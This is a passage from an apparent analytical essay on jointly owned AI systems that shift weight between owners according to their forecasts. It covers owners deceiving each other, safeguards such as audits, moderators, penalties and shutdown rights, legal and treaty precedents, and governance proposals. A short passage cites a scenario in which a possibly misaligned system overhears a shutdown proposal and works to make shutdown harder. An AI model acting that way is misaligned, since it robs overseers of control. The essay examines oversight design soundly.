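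A capped system has the same weakness as one with fixed weights if it can commit in advance, because it could instruct the baker before any weight has moved. It also still plans for Bob using his false beliefs. Over a long run, the cap prevents the owners from rewarding real expertise. However many shipments Alice forecasts better than Bob, the weights never go past 2 to 1 in her favor, even if giving her more weight would have helped them both.

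### Fairness and willingness to cooperate

Removing the bet also makes it more profitable to bluff in the negotiations. Suppose each owner would get 10 without a deal, but Alice claims she would get 24. If the bet is available, both expect 27, so her claim changes nothing. If the robot can only share the cake without betting, the owners have to meet her claim by agreeing to a 40% chance that she gets the whole cake and an even split otherwise. She then expects 24 and Bob expects 12, which he accepts because it is more than 10.

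The main objection to any such rule is that the owners may not agree to it. Critch and Russell argue that systems that account for differences in belief are more attractive to share, and a less attractive bargain could bring back the race that a joint system was meant to prevent. Owners may also reject pooling because it may not benefit all of them. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* scores each outcome for a member by the logarithm of the probability that the member gave it. By this measure, a linear pool can never benefit every member, and a logarithmic pool can do so only if there are at least three possible outcomes. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) finds that even when a group is allowed to leave some options unranked, it is hard to respect every unanimous preference without ignoring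 some members.

Suppose Alice and Bob could each get 22 from a robot of their own. They would refuse to share a robot that halves the cake, because each would get only 20, but they would share one that settles the bet, because each expects 27. Under any shared probability, though, the bet is worth 30 in total, while two separate robots are worth 44. Alice and Bob would cooperate because of the bet, but a neutral observer would prefer this only if separate robots caused more than 14 points of harm that the owners had not counted.

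Alice and Bob could also bet less. Suppose the robot draws a random number before it sees the cake, settles the bet with a 30% chance and otherwise halves the cake. Each owner expects 22.1, just enough to make signing worthwhile. The arrangement is worth 37 in total under any shared probability, so it is worth having if separate robots would do more than 7 points of harm. The smaller bet also reduces the gain from lying. If Alice and Bob really agreed about the colour, neither would sign, and each would get 22 alone. Alice would gain 5 by deceiving Bob into the full bet, but only 0.1 by deceiving him into the smaller one. By her probabilities, the smaller bet would leave him with 14.9 instead of 3.

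The size of that bet depends on what the owners say they could get alone, and they can exaggerate. If Alice claims 26, the robot has to settle the bet six times out of seven. Bob will probably not object, since he expects to win.

Critch told Filan that he has no theorem for the right balance between bringing everyone together and making sure the agreement they sign is fair. Judging from the cake example, the right balance seems to depend on how much harm separate systems would cause. A family that ends up with two robots has lost little, so it can reasonably refuse all bets. For two nations that would otherwise race to build powerful AI, the harm could be large enough to justify a bet that one of them will regret.

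## Safeguards in joint ventures and treaties

Owners who want to keep some of the bet can write an agreement that makes deceit harder and less rewarding. The first safeguards apply before anyone signs, when an owner has the most to gain from lying.

### Checking and pooling evidence

Bob could have exposed the forged bakery order by phoning the bakery. Owners can require every document to come directly from whoever made it, or have an auditor check it at the source. This catches most forgeries at little cost, but it doesn't reveal documents that an owner withholds. Checking alone also wouldn't deter Alice. If Bob discovers the forgery and they halve the cake, she gets 20, the same as if she had been honest, so she loses nothing by trying.

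Owners can also pool their evidence so that neither depends on what the other chooses to show, but competitors may refuse. In *Prediction-sharing During Training and Inference*, Gafni, Gradwohl and Tennenholtz (2024) study two firms that compete by predicting the same outcomes, such as which borrowers will repay a loan. The firms can share their predictions for past cases, for new ones, for both or for neither. If they are equally accurate, sharing everything suits both. But if a wrong prediction costs as much as a right one earns, the more accurate firm can only lose by sharing, so it will refuse. Owners who worry about trade secrets could share predictions and keep the underlying data private, as the firms in this model do. They could also use past predictions to judge how reliable a partner has been.

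### Moderators and private reports

Critch and Krueger propose a service in which a moderator helps the overseers of an AI system settle factual disagreements. The moderator does not need to know the answer. In their example, two people disagree about whether a workshop clashes with a conference, and the organiser asks both to check with the people running the conference. Similarly, if two AI development teams each expected to win a race, a moderator could help them agree on the likely winner. They could then merge and give that team slightly more influence. The moderator might also notice that an overseer's view of a risk reflects a conflict of interest, and suggest that the overseer stay out of the decision.

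Critch and Krueger cite Scott Aaronson's 2005 result that two people can bring their probabilities within ε of each other by exchanging about 1/ε² bits. To get within five percentage points, they would need about 400 bits, or 50 characters of plain text. But this assumes that they start from a common prior and send honest messages. Moderation can clear up misunderstandings, but it is weak against someone like Alice, who earns more if the disagreement lasts.

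Critch and Krueger warn that a moderator that pushes too hard for agreement can cause groupthink, and that research on how people change their minds can also help manipulate them. An owner who secretly controlled the moderator could use it to persuade a partner who had already agreed to listen to it. The owners should therefore choose the moderator together, and each should have its own advisers check what the moderator says.

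Critch and Krueger also suggest letting each owner report to the system privately. Bob could then admit that he was confused about something without Alice finding out, which makes it harder for her to design evidence around his beliefs. The baker's phone calls, for example, worked because Alice knew that Bob's probability of red was 0.5. If it had been 0.55, the same calls would have gained her nothing.

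A crude forgery would still work, because it could convince Bob almost regardless of what he already believed. Private reports also make it easier to lie to the system. The system's actions may still reveal what the reports contain. If the robot proposes the even bet, Alice can infer that Bob expects green. Critch and Krueger mention differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide any one person's contribution. With only two owners, enough noise to hide Bob's report would probably also make the report useless.

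The owners need privacy from the system too. Critch and Krueger imagine a committee member who suspects that the system is misaligned and should be shut down. The member may be afraid to say so if the system could hear about the proposal and make shutdown harder. Critch and Krueger suggest designing the system to ignore any private discussions that leak to it, but point out that the committee might then never notice the leaks. They also think systems that predict a committee's decisions could be useful, but warn that such predictions would make the committee easier to manipulate.

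### Disclosure on condition

An owner may withhold evidence because a partner could misuse it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example of two countries close to war over territory. Country A offers to divide it, and Country B either accepts or fights. A does not know whether B's army is weak or strong. Inspectors could find out, but they would also discover a weak point that A could attack.

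Suppose the territory is worth 100 and a war would cost each side 10. B would win 20% of the time if weak and 60% if strong, and A thinks there is a 10% chance that B is strong. A weak B will accept an offer of 10, but a strong B needs 50. A does better on average by offering 10 than by offering 50, so they fight if B is strong. B then gets 50 on average and A gets 30. Both would do better if B took 60 and A took 40, but B will not let the inspectors in.

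As a remedy, each side submits a program that can read the other's. B's program reveals its secrets only if A's is committed to the agreed division and to leaving the weak point alone. Otherwise, it reveals nothing and punishes A. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a *folk theorem* for such programs, showing that they can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as the others could limit them to through punishment. These outcomes include every one that is efficient given the true facts. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that ordinary bargaining cannot guarantee efficiency when valuations are private.

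The simplest version cooperates only with the exact programs it expects. A more flexible version simulates the other program and cooperates if that program would. It sometimes cooperates without checking, so that the two programs don't simulate each other forever, but this leaves it slightly open to exploitation.

For this to work, a player must be able to prove that what they disclose is true and that the program they show is the one that will act for them. Showing the program could also reveal the secret. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest placing copies of both agents in a sealed computing environment, where they can inspect each other. If a copy tries to send out something that a program has refused to disclose, the environment deletes its contents. They acknowledge that no existing human institution or AI system has the transparency and ability to commit that the theorem requires. Companies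 could use a cruder version, in which an auditor receives both companies' documents and releases them at the same time.

Conditional disclosure suits an owner who fears being exploited. It helps less if the owner withholds evidence to profit from the partner's ignorance. Bob could refuse to bet until Alice shows him the baker's order. She would then get 20 whether or not she showed it, so she would gain nothing by hiding it. But Bob has to know that the order exists, as he did for disclosure by unravelling. The theorem also assumes a common prior, which the owners of a shared system may not have.

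### What the law requires of partners

The classic American case on what joint venturers must tell each other arose from a hotel on Fifth Avenue, which Walter Salmon leased in 1902 for 20 years. Morton Meinhard paid half the cost of converting and running it in return for a share of the profits, and Salmon managed it. Less than four months before the lease ended, the landowner offered Salmon a new one that covered the hotel and the neighbouring lots and could last 80 years. Salmon signed it through his own company without telling Meinhard.

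In *Meinhard v Salmon* (1928), the Court of Appeals of New York held that joint venturers owe each other "the duty of the finest loyalty", and that Salmon should have told Meinhard about the offer of a new lease, though it did not accuse Salmon of deliberate fraud. Meinhard got half of the new venture, less the small extra stake that Salmon needed to keep control. The court refused to guess whether Meinhard could have won the lease if he had known about it. This helps partners who had information withheld from them, because they can rarely prove what they would have done with it.

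However, the duty applies while the venture is running, and the court contrasted it with the looser standards for people dealing at arm's length. Owners still negotiating a shared system would usually be at arm's length, so they would have to rely mainly on fraud law.

A recent fraud case closely resembles the bets in a shared system, because one side in effect accepted a bet after the other had misled it about the odds. In 2019 Johnson & Johnson agreed to buy Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, for $3.4 billion plus up to $2.35 billion if its products reached ten milestones. One milestone, worth $100 million, depended on regulatory approval for a lung treatment that used a Johnson & Johnson catheter. *Delaware Supreme Court's Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract* (Holmes, Halper et al., 2026) explains that Johnson & Johnson portrayed this payment as "essentially certain".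 It did not mention that a patient had recently died in a study of the catheter, or that the Food and Drug Administration was investigating. Auris accepted the conditional payment instead of more money up front.

In *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the finding of fraud. Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented Auris's former shareholders, puts the final judgment at about $811 million, including damages for breach of contract.

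The ruling also shows that owners can lose this protection by promising that they did not rely on anything said outside the contract. Delaware courts will enforce such a promise if it is clear. Johnson & Johnson had made one but Auris had not, so Auris's shareholders could still sue. A contract cannot protect a party that deliberately lies in it. Owners should therefore put the most important facts in the agreement and avoid promising that they relied on nothing else.

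Co-owners should also plan for changes in the procedure that determines whether an event has occurred. One of Johnson & Johnson's milestone payments depended on a particular type of FDA clearance, and the FDA later closed that route for the product. The court refused to rewrite the milestone because the parties could have foreseen the problem. A shared system would face a similar difficulty if a regulator changed its procedure or someone replaced a sensor. Johnson & Johnson also controlled the work that determined whether it would have to pay. The court enforced the company's promise to put as much effort into that work as into its own priority products, and found that it had broken the promise.

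Legal remedies are slow. The shareholders sued in October 2020 and got their final judgment in January 2026, almost seven years after the sale. A shared system could act on a false belief for that long. The victim must also show that the other side knew its statement was false or was reckless about the truth, which is hard to prove about a forecast.

### Terms for a running system

Once the system is running, an owner might tamper with what it observes. Alice's red lamp would not work if the robot learned the cake's colour from cameras that neither owner controlled. Independent channels cost money, and an owner may try to bribe whoever runs them. It is safer to use two channels and leave the weights unchanged if the channels give different readings.

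The agreement can also list the events that may change the weights and exclude any that an owner controls, such as whether the lamp in Alice's office is on. A short list is easier to monitor but rules out honest bets on everything else. Alice can still mislead Bob about an event on the list, though a cap on the weights would limit the damage. Lies about other events can still distort the system's plans for Bob.

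If deceit is discovered, the system can restore the weights the co-owners would have had without it. In the shipment example, suppose Bob's forecast of 0.5 came from a forged record, and he would otherwise have shared Alice's forecast of 0.6. After 100 shipments, the system could return the weights from 88–12 to 50–50, but it could not undo the decisions it had already made.

Restoring the weights does little to deter forgery, because Alice keeps her gain whenever nobody catches her. In the cake example, she gets 20 by being honest and 27 by forging successfully. If Bob can prove the forgery half the time before the robot divides the cake, a penalty of 7 on top of restoring the weights would cancel her expected gain. The penalty rises to 21 if he can prove it a quarter of the time, and to 63, more than the value of two whole cakes, if he can prove it a tenth of the time. The owners would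 have to secure a penalty that large with a deposit or something else they both value.

Penalties also give owners a reason to make false accusations. An owner who has fairly lost weight in the system's decisions could claim to have been deceived, and might even forge evidence. Requiring accusers to pay a deposit would discourage this, but it would also discourage honest victims who could not afford one.

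A misled owner may want to stop the system as soon as they become suspicious. Critch and Krueger describe ways to share the power to shut it down, such as requiring a password from every owner or giving each owner a separate component. They warn that owners might shut the system down so often that it would no longer be worth sharing, and that a malicious owner could threaten a shutdown to get their way.

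A right to stop the system can also let an owner undo the bet. Suppose Bob can cancel it after seeing a red cake and make the robot cut the cake in half. Alice then gets half of a red cake and none of a green one, for an expected payoff of 18, so she would rather halve the cake from the start and get 20. It is therefore better if an owner can pause the system while someone investigates, but can't cancel a bet because they are losing.

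### A false declaration and its aftermath

States cannot usually sue each other for fraudulent inducement, so arms-control treaties rely on declarations and inspections. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997) describes a declaration North Korea made in the early 1990s that turned out to be false. North Korea had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, and the treaty required it to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear material. The inspection agreement took effect in April 1992, almost five years late.

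The following month, North Korea declared its nuclear material and facilities. It showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said this was all it had separated, in a single operation in 1990. The agency's analysis showed that there had been several operations and that the plutonium did not match the waste. The United States also supplied satellite images of two undeclared buildings of a type commonly used to store nuclear waste. North Korea had camouflaged the buildings with trees and by other means.

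The samples worked as evidence because North Korea could not easily make the plutonium and the waste support the same false account. A shared AI system could likewise check an owner's claims against records that would be hard to falsify consistently. The satellite images came from a rival government, so the agency had reason to check them on the ground. North Korea refused inspections, saying the buildings were military. According to the IAEA, when the two sides met in Vienna in late 1992, North Korean officials said that taking samples during a visit would not be "normal".

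The agency demanded a special inspection in February 1993. In March, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The United States persuaded it to suspend its withdrawal one day before the notice was due to take effect. In May 1994, North Korea hurriedly removed its reactor's fuel in a way that made it almost impossible to determine how much plutonium the reactor had produced.

That October, North Korea agreed to freeze its programme. In return, a consortium would supply two modern reactors costing about $4 billion. The agency would have to wait at least five years to inspect the suspect buildings. Critics said the deal rewarded North Korea for stopping something it should never have started, but few could suggest a credible alternative. The agreement broke down in 2002, and North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006.

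The inspectors caught the lie within months, but the other states could not make North Korea correct it. Owners of a shared system should therefore decide in advance what happens if someone blocks an inspection or destroys evidence. For example, the system could stop shifting weight toward that owner. They also need a notice period for leaving, and their right to inspect should continue until they settle any open dispute. Otherwise an owner could escape the penalty for deceit by leaving. If the owners renegotiate the policy, they should check the evidence again.

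Rival states sometimes cooperate on verification. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites a 1988 joint experiment in which the United States and the Soviet Union tested ways to monitor each other's nuclear explosions. Verifying AI agreements raises new technical problems. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that many of the ideal methods are not yet feasible, but that inspectors with physical access to data centres could often do the job instead. Inspectors could check how many chips a partner was running, but would find it much harder to establish what the partner believed.

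### Proposals for jointly governed AI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is the most detailed recent plan for a jointly owned system. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The plan uses Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite network, as its model. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founding members 15%. Countries that follow the rules would share another 10%, and new members could buy the rest.

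Votes would depend on equity, so members would not gain votes by predicting accurately. The United States could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine countries in the draft treaty). Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model and have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

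These arrangements are meant to stop one country from seizing the system and would do less to stop members from deceiving each other. Members would negotiate a permanent agreement within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived. A member that wanted to negotiate earlier or later would have a reason to mislead the committee. Forethought calls the plan a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

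Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes spreading ownership through shares in AI companies, with stronger corporate governance and a legal framework set by governments. He describes this as close to the status quo. Shareholders can already bet on their forecasts by trading shares, so his proposal would keep some of the market's reward for accuracy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would instead have states restrict AI development together. The United States and China would form the first executive council, and technical staff would track chips, verify their use and combine information from different sources.

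In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). In October, the White House and several companies released a voluntary commitment, which *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono 2026) describes as a path toward self-regulation. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint standards body that they hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

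These steps concern shared rules for separate systems. As of early December 2026, no government or company appears to have announced a jointly owned frontier system, or any system that shifts priority between its owners according to their predictions. Private arrangements may exist, but there is no public record of anyone using the safeguards described here in such a system.

### An agreement between two companies

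Suppose two battery companies, Alder and Birch, have equal weight in an AI system that runs their joint laboratory. In a year, the system will divide $100 million worth of laboratory time between them. Before then, a regulator will rule on a new type of battery cell. Alder thinks there is an 80% chance of approval, and Birch thinks 40%. Birch would raise its estimate to 60% if it saw the results of Alder's unpublished test. The rest of the disagreement comes from their different opinions of the regulator.

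Each company's utility is the logarithm of the laboratory time it gets, so its share of that time equals its current weight. The table shows the guaranteed amount, in millions of dollars, that would be as good as each company's position, calculated with Alder's probabilities for both companies.

| What Alder does | Birch's probability of approval | Alder, no cap | Birch, no cap | Alder, 2-to-1 cap | Birch, 2-to-1 cap |
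|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the test | 60% | 51.3 | 46.8 | 51.3 | 46.8 |
| Withholds it | 40% | 54.8 | 39.2 | 58.0 | 38.3 |
| Forges a failed test | 10% | 64.7 | 16.6 | 58.0 | 38.3 |

A cap of 2 to 1 leaves the honest bet alone and halves Alder's gain from forgery, from $13.4 million to $6.7 million. But it almost doubles the gain from withholding the test, because it protects Alder if the regulator rejects the cell. With the cap, Alder has no need to forge anything, since silence pays just as well. The companies therefore need to check for missing records as carefully as for false ones. They could agree on these terms:

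1. Each company gives an auditor all its test records on the cell. The auditor compares them with the logs of the test equipment and releases both sets at the same time.
2. Each company states in the contract that its records are genuine and complete. Neither promises to disregard what the other has said elsewhere.
3. A moderator chosen by both companies helps them discuss what they still disagree about. Each then sends its forecast privately to the system.
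4. Only the regulator's published ruling can change the weights, and the ratio cannot go past 2 to 1. The system reads the ruling directly from the regulator's register.
5. If there is no ruling within the year, the companies get equal time. A company that caused the delay gets the smaller of the two shares it could have received after a ruling.
6. If the auditor finds that a company forged or withheld a record, the system works out the shares that honesty would have produced. It then gives a quarter of the guilty company's share to the other.
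7. Either company can pause the system for 30 days, but changing the policy requires both. A company can leave with six months' notice, and the auditor can still inspect its records until any dispute is over.

The penalty in the sixth term deters Alder if it expects the auditor to catch it at least 30% of the time. If the chance were only 10%, the penalty would have to be about two thirds of Alder's share to deter it. Without the fifth term, Alder might stall the application to get half of the available time, rather than the third it would get after a rejection.

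Alder could still misreport its forecast. If Birch honestly reports 60%, Alder does best by reporting about 75% instead of its true forecast of 80%. Alder gains $0.3 million from the lie, which costs Birch about $0.6 million by Birch's own forecast. The companies could reasonably tolerate a lie this small, since nobody could prove it.

The bet may not be worth the cost of the safeguards. Once Birch has seen the test, each company values the bet at only a little over $1 million more than an equal division of the time. If the safeguards cost more than about $2.4 million in total, Alder and Birch would do better to divide the time equally, which would also remove Alder's incentive to hide its test to win the bet. But if they sincerely disagreed as much as Alice and Bob, with one at 90% and the other at 10%, an uncapped bet would be worth about $22 million to each company, enough to pay for extensive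 auditing.
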